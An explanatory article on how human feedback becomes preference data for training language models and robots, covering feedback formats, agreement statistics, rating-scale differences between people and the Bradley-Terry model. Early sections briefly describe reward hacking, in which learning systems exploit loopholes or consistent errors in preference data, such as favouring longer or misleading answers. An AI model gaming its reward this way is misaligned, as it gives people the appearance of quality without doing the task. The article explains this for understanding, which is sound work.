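# Which forms of human feedback produce the most reliable preference data

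## What is preference data, and how is its reliability measured?

Preference data are records of human judgments used to infer which outputs people prefer. A record may hold the better of two chatbot answers, a score for a summary, or a person's rewrite of a clumsy email. Developers use these records to train language models (the programs behind chatbots) and robots on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success, such as writing a tactful letter or tidying a kitchen. Developers get the records from annotators, people who judge or write outputs for training or evaluation, usually for pay.

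Automatic checks have replaced annotators where a computer can verify the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. Human judgment is still in demand elsewhere. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave story writing as an example of a task that no rule can grade. It also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, although these companies had the strongest models and could have used them instead.

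### From judgments to a trained model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its behavior before this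 step.

The reward model learns its scores from annotators' choices between pairs of items. The Bradley-Terry model is a formula that turns the difference between two items' hidden scores into the probability that a person picks one over the other. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices.

Robots can learn the same way. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn where its new owners keep things. A person might watch two attempts at clearing a table and pick the better one. A reward model fitted to many such choices scores new attempts while the robot practises. Writing the scoring rule by hand is risky because learning systems find loopholes that earn reward without doing the job (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of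 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

A learned reward has loopholes too. No person looks at most of the outputs in the last step of training, so the language model can exploit any consistent mistake in the preference data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that reward models became untrustworthy when training pushed towards very high scores. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, but they depend on the data just as much.

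### Five forms of feedback on one medical question

Suppose someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. Answer A states in three sentences that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood-pressure drugs, that paracetamol is usually the safer first choice, and that a pharmacist can check the combination. Answer B fills a page, with headings and an account of how anti-inflammatory drugs work, but near the end it wrongly states that ibuprofen does not interact with blood-pressure drugs.

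- **Rating.** The annotator scores each answer on a fixed scale, perhaps 6 out of 7 for A and 3 for B. A rubric score is a rating built by adding up points for written criteria, such as one point for mentioning the interaction and one for sending the person to a pharmacist.
- **Pairwise comparison.** The annotator says that A is better than B. Some interfaces allow a tie, and some ask how much better.
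- **Ranking.** This takes at least one more answer. If answer C says only "ask your doctor", the annotator might order them A, C, B. A shortcut called best-worst scaling asks only for the best and the worst of a small set, usually four.
- **Correction.** The annotator edits B, deleting the false sentence and putting a warning in its place.
- **Demonstration.** The annotator ignores both answers and writes one from scratch.

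Comparisons and rankings give ordinal data, meaning they show which answer is better but not by how much. Ratings appear to be cardinal, which would mean they also show by how much, but one annotator's 6 may be another's 4. Corrections and demonstrations contain no stated preference, so using them as preference data requires assuming that the edited version is better than the original, or that what the annotator wrote is what people want.

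### Reliability, validity and information

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity is the degree to which a measurement tracks what it is meant to measure. Suppose ten hurried annotators are asked which of two responses gives safer medical advice, and all ten choose the longer one because it looks thorough. If they all make the same choice a week later, their judgments are perfectly reliable but not valid, and a reward model trained on them learns to score longer responses higher.

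Such cases occur in real data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) warned in *HelpSteer2* that reward models trained on plain two-way choices can learn to reward length instead of quality, since longer answers tend to be more helpful on average. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that lying isn't helpful, but they still often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The reward model showed a similar weakness on a few test items, where it confidently preferred a thorough-sounding but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance.

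High agreement between AI annotators is also not proof of reliable judgment. In *TaP* (2025), language models that judged 300 pairs of answers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. The models could have agreed more because they judged better or because they shared the same biases, and the agreement rate does not show which. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had already found one such bias: model judges of that time could wrongly rate an answer higher after it was padded with a reworded copy of its own list.

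Reliability matters because it limits validity. In classical measurement theory, the correlation between a set of scores and anything else, including true quality, cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. For example, scores with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate at most 0.7 with true quality.

Reliability is also different from information, which is how much a learner gains from each judgment. If answer B is gibberish, every annotator will correctly choose A every time, but a reward model that already scores gibberish low will learn almost nothing from those choices. The format also limits how much information a judgment can carry. A two-way choice carries at most one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question), a 7-point rating at most 2.8 bits, and a ranking of four answers, which has 24 possible orders, at most 4.6 bits. Noise reduces the amount actually conveyed in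 every format.

Designers sometimes accept less agreement between annotators to get more informative comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed their experts only the two strongest candidate reports for each question, reasoning that easy pairs teach a model less. People also disagree most about close pairs, so a team that tried to maximise agreement would choose easy pairs and get worse training data.

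### The statistics of agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people judge the same item alike. The raw percentage flatters the annotators, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When each of two options wins about half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa equals twice the observed agreement minus one. Raw agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26, so a ten-point drop in raw agreement removes more than two fifths of the agreement beyond chance. Annotators in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) agreed on 65.1% of choices after the researchers removed ties. The formula gives a kappa of 0.302 for that figure, close to the reported 0.304.

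When one label is rare, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged whether an AI agent's message leaked private details and whether it omitted something needed. Raw agreement was similar, at 78.4% for leaks and 75.8% for omissions, but kappa was 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions. Annotators marked just 16.5% of messages as omitting anything, so two people labelling at random at that rate would already agree 72% of the time. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which two annotators agreed on 97.75% of 400 judgments about whether a request was natural and answerable, yet kappa was −0.010. One annotator objected to three requests and the other to six, with no overlap, so the low kappa is informative because it reflects their failure to agree on any of the exceptions. Readers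 need raw agreement, kappa and the frequency of each label together to interpret any of them.

For numerical ratings, the standard statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between items. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) distinguishes two versions. Suppose one annotator scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and another scores the same answers 5, 6 and 7. The consistency version ignores the constant two-point gap and equals 1, while the absolute-agreement version counts the gap as error and equals 0.33. When consistency is well above absolute agreement, some annotators systematically score higher than others.

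Split-half reliability works for any format that produces a score for each item, whether from ratings or from wins in pairwise comparisons. The researcher randomly splits each item's judgments in half, computes a score for the item from each half, and correlates the two sets of scores across items, usually averaging the correlation over many random splits.

Test-retest agreement is how often the same person gives the same judgment of the same item on two occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, but it suggests that some of the disagreement between people arises because each person's own judgments are inconsistent. For numerical scores, researchers use the intraclass correlation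 to measure test-retest agreement too, but Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus in the literature about which version to compute.

### What averaging buys

Developers rarely need one annotator's judgment to be reliable. They need the average to be. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judgments when a single judgment has reliability r:

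k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With r = 0.3, nine annotators reach a reliability of 2.7 / 3.4 = 0.79 and ten reach 3.0 / 3.7 = 0.81, so it takes about ten to reach 0.8, a common target. Split-half correlations need correcting with the same formula, using k = 2, because each half contains only half the data.

A starting value of 0.3 is realistic. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers scored 900 chatbot responses, and agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.320 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. Two individual workers would agree less, because averaging reduces the noise in individual scores.

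The formula also shows how the same data can look good or excellent, depending on whether a report gives the reliability of one rater or of the average of many. In the *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, the intraclass correlation was 0.751 for a single listener and 0.99 for the average of all listeners. The verbal labels for these values are also inconsistent. That paper and *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* both attribute their labels to the same guideline by Koo and Li, but 0.45 is "fair" in the first and "poor" in the second.

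Spearman-Brown assumes that annotators err independently. If they all favour long answers, averaging only measures that bias more precisely. It also assumes that disagreement is error. In the study by Lv and colleagues, experts agreed with each other on 71.4% of report pairs. That figure could arise if every pair had a better report and each expert found it 83% of the time, in which case a majority of three would find it 92% of the time. It could also arise if all experts agreed on 43% of pairs and split at random on the rest, where more votes would not identify a better report. Lv and colleagues call 71.4% a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, which holds in the second case but is far too low in the first.

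*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that single annotators agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, and the majority of three annotators on 77%. The majority should have reached about 78% if all the disagreement had been independent error, and should have shown no gain if annotators had been choosing at random on pairs where opinion was evenly split. Most of the disagreement therefore looks like error that extra annotators can remove, at least for short texts, though matters of taste may well behave differently.

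### Agreement rates in well-known datasets

The most often quoted figures come from 2020 to 2022 and concern models long since superseded. The table also includes recent figures. Of the recent sources, *AttuneBench* (2026), in which three people judged emotionally sensitive conversations, is at the low end, and Tamber and colleagues' comparisons of privacy behaviour are at the high end.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Kappa |
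|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 | Annotators with each other, summaries | 72% | ≈ 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Annotators who supplied training data | 72.6% | ≈ 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Annotators who supplied none | 77.3% | ≈ 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Researchers with annotators | about 63% | ≈ 0.26 |
| Lv and colleagues, 2026 | Experts with each other, research reports | 71.4% | 0.41 |
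| Tamber and colleagues, 2026 | Annotators with each other, privacy | 78.1% | 0.61 |
| *AttuneBench*, 2026 | Three annotators, emotional conversations | 57.6% | −0.02 to 0.23 |

*Kappas marked ≈ apply the formula for balanced two-way choices to the raw rate; the others are as reported.*

The 63% for Anthropic's helpful and harmless data measures how often the company's researchers agreed with its annotators, not how often the annotators agreed with each other. In the InstructGPT figures, the annotators who supplied no training data had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with each other more often than those who had passed it.

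Recent agreement rates cover much the same range as the old ones. Subject matter accounts for part of the spread, and difficulty accounts for more. In Lv and colleagues' data, kappa ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of their hardest comparisons, 80% of their easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed. That range, from one group doing one task, is wider than the gap between most rows of the table.

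### Comparing one format with another

Agreement figures for ratings and comparisons are even less comparable with each other, because the two formats define agreement differently. If one annotator scores answer A at 6 and answer B at 4, and another scores them 5 and 3, their exact agreement on ratings is 0%, but their agreement on comparisons is 100% because both put A above B. Two people would also agree by chance 14% of the time on a 7-point scale with evenly spread scores, compared with 50% of the time on a two-way choice.

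How ties are counted changes the agreement rate even within one feedback format. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that human experts agreed with each other 63% of the time when ties counted as a third option, for which chance is 33%, and 81% of the time when ties were dropped. Both figures come from the same experts and the same set of answers. After correcting for chance, agreement is still lower with ties (0.45) than without them (0.62), because dropping ties also removes the closest cases.

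For scales with many points, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. By this measure, Wang, Dong and colleagues reached 0.791 for 5-point ratings of helpfulness, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues reached 0.890 for comparisons with six degrees of strength. These values are little evidence of whether people rate or compare more consistently, because they describe only the data left after filtering. Agreement on the ratings started at 0.465 and rose as the team clarified its guidelines and excluded about half of all annotations. Both teams also collected up to five judgments per item, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped items on which those three still differed widely. Keeping the best three of five raises agreement even when people answer at random. If there are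 only two possible answers, at least three of the five will always match.

In robotics, *TrustRoboReward* (2026) found that a reward model's judgments correlated 0.42 with human ratings when the model scored attempts one at a time and 0.55 when it compared them in pairs. These correlations measure how closely the model agrees with people in each format, not how consistent people's own judgments are.

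Three kinds of test compare ratings and direct choices more fairly. The simplest converts both formats to the same orderings: if an annotator rated A above B, count that as a choice of A, then compute agreement on the same pairs for both formats. Equal ratings become ties, and the result can depend on how ties are treated. When the MT-Bench paper converted GPT-4's single scores this way, they matched human choices 60% of the time with ties included, compared with 66% for GPT-4's direct comparisons. With ties dropped, both matched 85% of the time. The whole difference came from how often single scoring gave two answers the same score, which reflects a lack of information more than poor judgment.

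A second test is to collect ratings and comparisons with the same budget of annotator time or money, then use split-half reliability to see which format produces more consistent item scores. The budgets should match because an annotator has to read two answers to make a comparison but only one to give a rating.

Neither of these tests would detect the bias of the ten annotators who love long answers. To detect it, a researcher can take items whose true order is known, such as a correct medical answer and a copy with a planted error, and count how often each format recovers that order. Few items have a known order in matters of taste, and results from planted errors may not carry over to them. Still, only this test of the three measures validity as well as reliability.

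## Why does one person's 7 mean something different from another's?

Two annotators can hold the same opinion of an answer and still rate it differently, because each has to decide what counts as a 7. Survey researchers call this scale-use heterogeneity. A simple model describes it with two numbers for each person:

rating = shift + stretch × opinion

The shift is how far a person's ratings sit above or below other people's, and the stretch is how widely the person spreads them. The opinion is what the person thinks of the item, on a common scale that nobody can observe directly.

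### What cancels and what does not

Suppose Ana and Ben agree completely about the two ibuprofen answers. On the common scale, both think A deserves a 6 and B, with its false sentence, deserves a 4. But Ana is strict, while Ben is generous and uses only the top of the scale.

| | Answer A | Answer B | A minus B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opinion | 6 | 4 | 2 | A |
| Ana (shift −1, stretch 1) | 5 | 3 | 2 | A |
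| Ben (shift 4, stretch 0.5) | 7 | 6 | 1 | A |

If Ana rates only A and gives it a 5, and Ben rates only B and gives it a 6, the pooled data rank B above A, even though A is the better answer. If a platform assigns each answer to one of the two raters at random, this pairing occurs one time in four.

When the same person rates both answers, subtraction removes the shift:

(shift + stretch × 6) − (shift + stretch × 4) = stretch × 2

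The stretch still affects the gap, so Ana reports a gap of 2 and Ben a gap of 1. Both gaps have the same sign because a stretch is always positive. A pairwise comparison records only this sign, so neither personal number affects it. The sign stays the same even when a person's scale is uneven, as long as they never give a better answer a lower number.

Differences in how much of the scale people use matter when annotators disagree. Suppose Ana prefers answer C to answer D by 2 points of opinion, and Ben prefers D by 3. Ana's ratings differ by 2, but Ben's differ by only 1.5 because he uses less of the scale. The average rating therefore favours C, although the average opinion favours D. Averaging gives more weight to people who use more of the scale. Counting only which answer each person prefers avoids this, but it produces a tie here and discards the fact that Ben's preference is stronger.

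Ratings do not always show which answer a person prefers, either. If Ben thinks one answer is a single point better than another, his ratings should differ by half a point, but the scale allows only whole numbers. He will often give both answers the same rating, whereas asking him which is better would have made him choose.

### Measuring scale use with calibration questions

The model is hard to fit because if Ben's ratings are high, he may be generous or he may have seen good answers. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, separated the two explanations with calibration questions designed to have the same true answer for everyone. In one, people rate how dark a shaded circle is from 0 to 100. If one person answers 40 and another 60, the gap reflects scale use and random error, since both saw the same circle.

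The researchers recruited US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 3,358 who passed their quality checks. Each respondent rated 33 aspects of their own life, such as happiness, and answered 18 calibration questions on the same kind of slider. Nine were visual questions about the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of regions on a map. For the other nine, respondents read a vignette, a short description of a situation such as how well a person remembers things, and rated it.

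When the researchers plotted one group's average answers against another's, the points fell close to a straight line, which supports describing people by a shift and a stretch. They measured both relative to the average respondent, using about 60 on the slider as the pivot:

rating = 60 + shift + stretch × (average person's rating − 60) + error

Shifts had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, or about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7. For 95% of people, the stretch lay between 0.4 and 1.6. If the average respondent rates something 80, a person at the bottom of that range would rate it 68 and a person at the top would rate it 92, even with no shift.

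Error was larger than either, with a standard deviation of about 18 points. On these estimates, correcting for the shift would remove only about a sixth of the unwanted variation in a rating near 60.

Much of how a person uses a rating scale stays the same from topic to topic. In a follow-up survey with 388 calibration questions on 60 topics, habits common to all topics explained roughly three fifths of the differences in scale use, and the rest was specific to the topic. Respondents who gave higher answers to the visual questions also rated their own lives slightly higher (a correlation of 0.12). The correlation was 0.39 for vignettes, but this is harder to interpret because people may imagine their own circumstances when a vignette leaves something out.

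After a median of seven weeks, 55% of the variation in shifts and 89% of the variation in stretches persisted. Many studies of repeated surveys subtract each person's average, which corrects for shifts but not for stretches, the more stable of the two.

Married people and people who often attended religious services tended to give higher ratings and spread them less, while unemployed respondents spread theirs more. But all the measured characteristics together explained only 7% of the variation in shifts and 14% of the variation in stretches, so a platform could not correct an annotator's ratings from their age, income and education alone.

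Adjustment barely changed the estimated links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as income or marriage, but it changed several links with anxiety. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this difference to where the answers fall on the slider. Demographic groups used the scale similarly around 70, near the average for life satisfaction, but differently around 55, near the average for the anxiety question. Adjustment changed estimates of inequality the most, cutting the variation in reported wellbeing by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing response error, and the rest came from correcting for differences in scale use.

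As a check, the researchers asked people to rate their height on the slider and, elsewhere in the survey, to give it in feet and inches. With both measures standardised, the slope linking them rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after adjustment, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The equivalent slope for weight rose from 0.40 to 0.91. These increases are good evidence that the adjustment removes something unwanted, but they overstate the role of scale use because the adjustment also removes response error.

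The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) collects two reviews of the work, by the wellbeing researchers Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, who both rated it very highly. Kaiser's main caveat is that the sample consists of American online workers, and he would like to see whether the findings hold in other countries and in more traditional survey panels. He sees a trade-off in choosing the questions. Different people are more likely to perceive a circle the same way than a story about someone's life, but they are more likely to rate the story the way they rate their own lives. He doubts that one question can meet both requirements. He also asked for a comparison with the standard statistical model for vignettes. He considers the small effect on life satisfaction the most important result, and good news for the field.

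Prati is concerned that most surveys have room for two or three calibration questions, not 18, and finds it unclear how well the correction works with so few. The researchers replied that they would consider this question in a revised version, which will add data from a large representative panel. Kaiser (2026), in *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, later proposed repeating the analysis with different sets of calibration questions. Stable results would suggest that people perceive the questions alike.

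### Comparing the remedies

Calibration questions compete with three other remedies. Each needs an assumption that the ratings alone cannot confirm.

| Remedy | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Standardising each annotator's scores | Everyone saw items of the same average quality and spread | Some annotators got harder prompts or better answers |
| Anchoring vignettes | Everyone pictures the described case alike and rates it on their usual scale | People fill in missing details from their own lives |
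| Calibration questions | Everyone perceives the item alike, and scale habits carry over to the real question | Habits differ by topic |
| Bayesian models of scale use | People's true opinions have the same average and spread | Some people really do like most things more |

**Standardising** subtracts an annotator's average rating from each of their ratings and divides the result by the standard deviation of their ratings. If the shift-and-stretch model holds and there is no error, this removes the annotator's personal shift and stretch exactly, but it makes each score depend on the average and spread of quality among the items that annotator happened to see.

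Suppose Ana rates three good answers, worth 5, 6 and 7 on the common scale, and Ben rates three poor ones, worth 1, 2 and 3. Standardising gives each of them scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so Ben's best answer, worth 3, ranks far above Ana's worst, worth 5. A company could have this problem if it sent its hardest medical prompts to doctors, since the models' worst answers would then look average. Random assignment prevents it if each annotator rates many items. If each rates only a few, one annotator may get a better batch by chance. Standardising also shrinks careless annotators' real opinions too much, because their errors inflate their standard deviation.

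Gary King and colleagues introduced **anchoring vignettes** in political science in 2004. Respondents rate themselves and the same fictional person, and researchers use the differences in the fictional person's ratings to put the self-ratings on one scale. The economist Angus Deaton objected that respondents may differ in how well they can imagine the fictional person's situation.

The wording of the vignettes affects whether people rank them in the intended order. In a pilot survey of 128 people by the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, 22% of those who saw one published set of three vignettes did not rank them as intended. All 64 people who saw a new set, which described feelings more than circumstances, ranked it as intended. At least 93% ranked visual items, such as circles and angles, as intended. The method requires people to rank vignettes correctly, but this is not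 enough, because people can agree that one life is better than another and still disagree about how good either is.

**Bayesian models** estimate everyone's scale use together. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001) treated each rating as a hidden continuous score that the respondent shifts and stretches in their own way to fit the available scale points. The model pulls each person's estimates towards the group average, most strongly when the person has given few informative answers, so a handful of high ratings is not enough to classify someone as a generous rater. This makes it more stable than standardising, but Benjamin and colleagues point out that both methods infer scale use from the same answers they are supposed to correct, so they misclassify a person who is truly satisfied with everything as a generous rater.

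In annotation work, a Bayesian model can avoid part of this problem by also estimating the quality of each item. This works only if annotators rate some of the same items. If Ana and Ben have no items in common, and no chain of other annotators links their items, we can't tell from the data whether Ben is generous or his items are good.

Correcting individual ratings is difficult even with good calibration data. With 18 questions per person, the typical uncertainty in a respondent's estimated stretch was 0.27, almost as large as the real variation between people (about 0.3). Recovering a person's opinion requires dividing by their estimated stretch, so an estimate too close to zero produces absurd values. Benjamin and colleagues therefore adjust averages and correlations for whole groups and advise against correcting individual ratings.

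### The case that people share a scale

Some researchers think the problem is smaller than it looks. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, argues that people who want to convey their feelings have good reason to use the same scale. He draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers cooperate in order to be understood, and the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on an obvious choice, known as a focal point. For an undefined scale from 0 to 10, *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, a summary of an earlier version of the argument, proposes a focal point that people don't have to work out consciously: the endpoints are the realistic limits of the feeling, and every step is the same size.

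Plant compares scales to measuring sticks, which might be bent (uneven steps) or of different lengths (different meanings for the same number). A scale with slightly uneven steps is still useful. He adds that random differences in scale use average out in a large sample, so only differences between whole groups distort the result. After reviewing the evidence on wellbeing, he concludes that plausible distortions would overturn few practical findings. He expects much of the argument to apply to other ratings of feelings, such as restaurant ratings.

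The best evidence on whether people space the points on a rating scale evenly comes from Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, who tested 1,268 people in the UK in four ways. They told a random half to treat the life satisfaction scale as linear and compared the two halves' answers. For height, and separately for weight, they compared people's ratings with the actual measurements. They also had people use sliders to show how far apart the points on the scale felt. They scored the results from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale whose whole range lies in a single jump. The four methods gave scores of 0.105, 0.111, 0.151 and 0.105, all close to equal steps, though the methods differed on which steps were larger.

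Even mild unevenness can change a study's conclusions. When Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed published wellbeing research, about 20% of the results could change sign under a distortion no larger than they considered plausible. The ratio between two effects, such as those of unemployment and income, could change tenfold. Ratings are therefore much more reliable evidence of the direction of a difference than of its size.

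These findings are compatible with those of Benjamin and colleagues. The UK experiment measured whether steps are equal for people on average, and people can all use equal steps while differing in shift and stretch. The weak links with demographics even support Plant, because they suggest that most differences in scale use are within groups and average out when researchers compare groups.

But these shifts average out only across many people. With a standard deviation of 7.9 points, random shifts move the average of 3,000 respondents by about 0.14 points out of 100, and the average of three annotators by about 4.5. Differences that are negligible in a national happiness survey can therefore change which of two similar chatbot answers scores higher.

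### What averaging ratings assumes about annotators

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) applied this debate to the evaluation of language models in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. The standard practice was to have annotators rate texts, often on a Likert scale (a short scale of whole numbers, usually 1 to 5), and rank the systems by average rating. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky showed that this practice treats each rating as a utility, an amount of benefit to the annotator, and relies on several assumptions that researchers rarely stated.

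Adding ratings assumes that the steps between them are equal. If an annotator regards the jump from 1 to 2 as larger than the jump from 2 to 3, the total misrepresents their opinion. Standardising the ratings does not help, because it shifts and rescales all the numbers without changing the relative size of the steps.

Rounding can reverse a preference even when the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose an annotator rounds every opinion up to the next whole number. System X writes two stories worth 2.9 each, and system Y writes one worth 2.1 and one worth 3.1. X has the higher true average, 2.9 to 2.6. But the annotator rates X's stories 3 and 3 and Y's stories 3 and 4, so Y has the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3.0. This can happen only when the true gap is smaller than one scale point, but researchers often compare systems that are about that close. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a scale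 from 0 to 100, which largely removes the rounding problem.

A finer scale doesn't correct for differences in how people use it. One annotator may give only scores from 0 to 10, and another only scores from 90 to 100. Drawing on earlier work in utility theory, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that averaging scores across people is sound if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outputs and gives them the same two scores. In translation, researchers can approximate this by showing annotators a correct and an incorrect reference translation. They can't do this for stories or open conversation, where excellent outputs may have little in common.

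Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. A chatbot that is usually better than another but occasionally produces offensive text may be unusable, however high its mean rating is.

Their experiment compared stories by people and by versions of GPT-3. Ratings on a 5-point scale recovered only two of the five preferences that the researchers expected, such as a preference for larger versions over smaller ones. Their alternative had annotators read samples from two systems and estimate how likely they were to prefer one system's output, and it recovered all five. Average ratings can therefore miss real differences, but the way people use the scale may not be the cause, because the two methods also asked different questions. Probabilities have agreed endpoints, but they don't fully remove differences in scale use, because some people give extreme probabilities more readily than others.

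### From life satisfaction to chatbot answers

Annotators probably have general scale habits too, since people who rate circles differently also rate their lives differently, and Benjamin and colleagues found similar patterns on eight other response scales. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also cite earlier language research that noticed strict and forgiving annotators. The exact numbers are less likely to apply to annotators, who work from written guidelines and rate one kind of item for weeks, which should bring their scales closer together. The part of scale use that depends on topic could also be larger or smaller for text than for wellbeing.

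Rating habits are in one respect easier to study with chatbot answers than with wellbeing, because two annotators can read the same answer. Nobody can experience another person's life in order to rate it, so wellbeing researchers have people rate circles and fictional people described in vignettes. A set of anchor answers that every annotator rates can serve the same purpose as the vignettes. Because the anchors belong to the same task as the other answers, habits measured on them should apply to the rest.

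Correcting scores with anchors is difficult because annotators may really disagree about an anchor's quality. If a doctor gives the flawed ibuprofen answer a 2 and a layperson gives it a 6, the doctor may have noticed the false sentence. Correcting that gap as a difference in scale use would erase the doctor's more valuable judgment. Anchors with planted errors reduce this risk for factual tasks if all annotators can spot the errors. They do not help with humour or tact, where an annotator who dislikes every joke looks the same as one who rates strictly.

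Prati's objection about the burden of extra questions applies less to annotation than to surveys. A wellbeing survey may ask each person only a few relevant questions, so adding three is a burden. An annotator who rates 500 answers can use 20 of those ratings, or 4%, for anchors. That is slightly more than the number of calibration questions in the wellbeing study.

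## How do comparisons become scores, and when do they beat ratings?

Pairwise comparisons remove differences in how people use a rating scale, but a reward model still has to give every answer a number. The statistical models that turn choices into numbers rely on people being inconsistent. If answer A beats answer B in 55 of 100 comparisons, the two are probably close in quality, whereas if A wins 95, they are probably far apart.

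### Thurstone's model

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone explained inconsistent choices by supposing that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. The impressions follow a bell curve around the item's typical value, q, and people choose whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment.

The difference between the impressions of A and B then follows a bell curve too. Its average is q_A − q_B, and its standard deviation is

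s_o = √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B)

where s_A and s_B are the spreads of the two impressions and r is the correlation between their errors. People choose A whenever the difference is positive, so

P(A beats B) = Φ((q_A − q_B) / s_o)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Solving this for q_A − q_B turns a proportion of wins into a distance. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, sets r to zero and gives every item the same spread s, so s_o is 1.414s. If A wins 70% of the time, the gap is 0.524 × 1.414s ≈ 0.74s, because Φ(0.524) ≈ 0.70.

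Thurstone saw two reasons why r, the correlation between a judge's impressions of the two items, might not be zero. A generous mood improves both impressions, which makes r positive and choices more consistent. Contrast makes r negative and choices less consistent, because an item that seems unusually good makes the other look worse. He thought zero was a safe assumption for complex items such as handwriting samples.

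### Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to three answers

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the bell curve with a similar one that is easier to compute:

P(A beats B) = e^(q_A) / (e^(q_A) + e^(q_B))

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) defines an item's strength as π = e^q, where q is the item's score, and scales the strengths so that the average q is zero. An item's strength is then its odds of beating an average item.

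Suppose annotators compare each pair of the three ibuprofen answers ten times. A is short and correct, B is long and contains the false sentence, and C is only "ask your doctor".

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Answer B | 3 | – | 6 | 9 |
| Answer C | 1 | 4 | – | 5 |

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make these results most probable. No formula gives them directly, but repeating a simple update does. Newman's rule for A is

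new π_A = [7 π_B/(π_A + π_B) + 9 π_C/(π_A + π_C)] / [3/(π_A + π_B) + 1/(π_A + π_C)]

with A's wins on top and its losses below. If every strength starts at 1, this gives (3.5 + 4.5) / (1.5 + 0.5) = 4. With the new value for A in place, the same rule gives 1.59 for B and then 0.79 for C. Dividing all three by their geometric mean, 1.71, gives 2.34, 0.93 and 0.46. Further rounds settle at 2.57, 0.85 and 0.46, and the logarithms of these strengths are the scores: 0.94 for A, −0.16 for B and −0.78 for C.

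Newman proved that his rule reaches the same answer as Zermelo's original, and it was over a hundred times faster in some of his tests. Han, Lu and Xu attributed this speed largely to updating the strengths one at a time (*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026). Updating them all at once can keep the estimates from converging.

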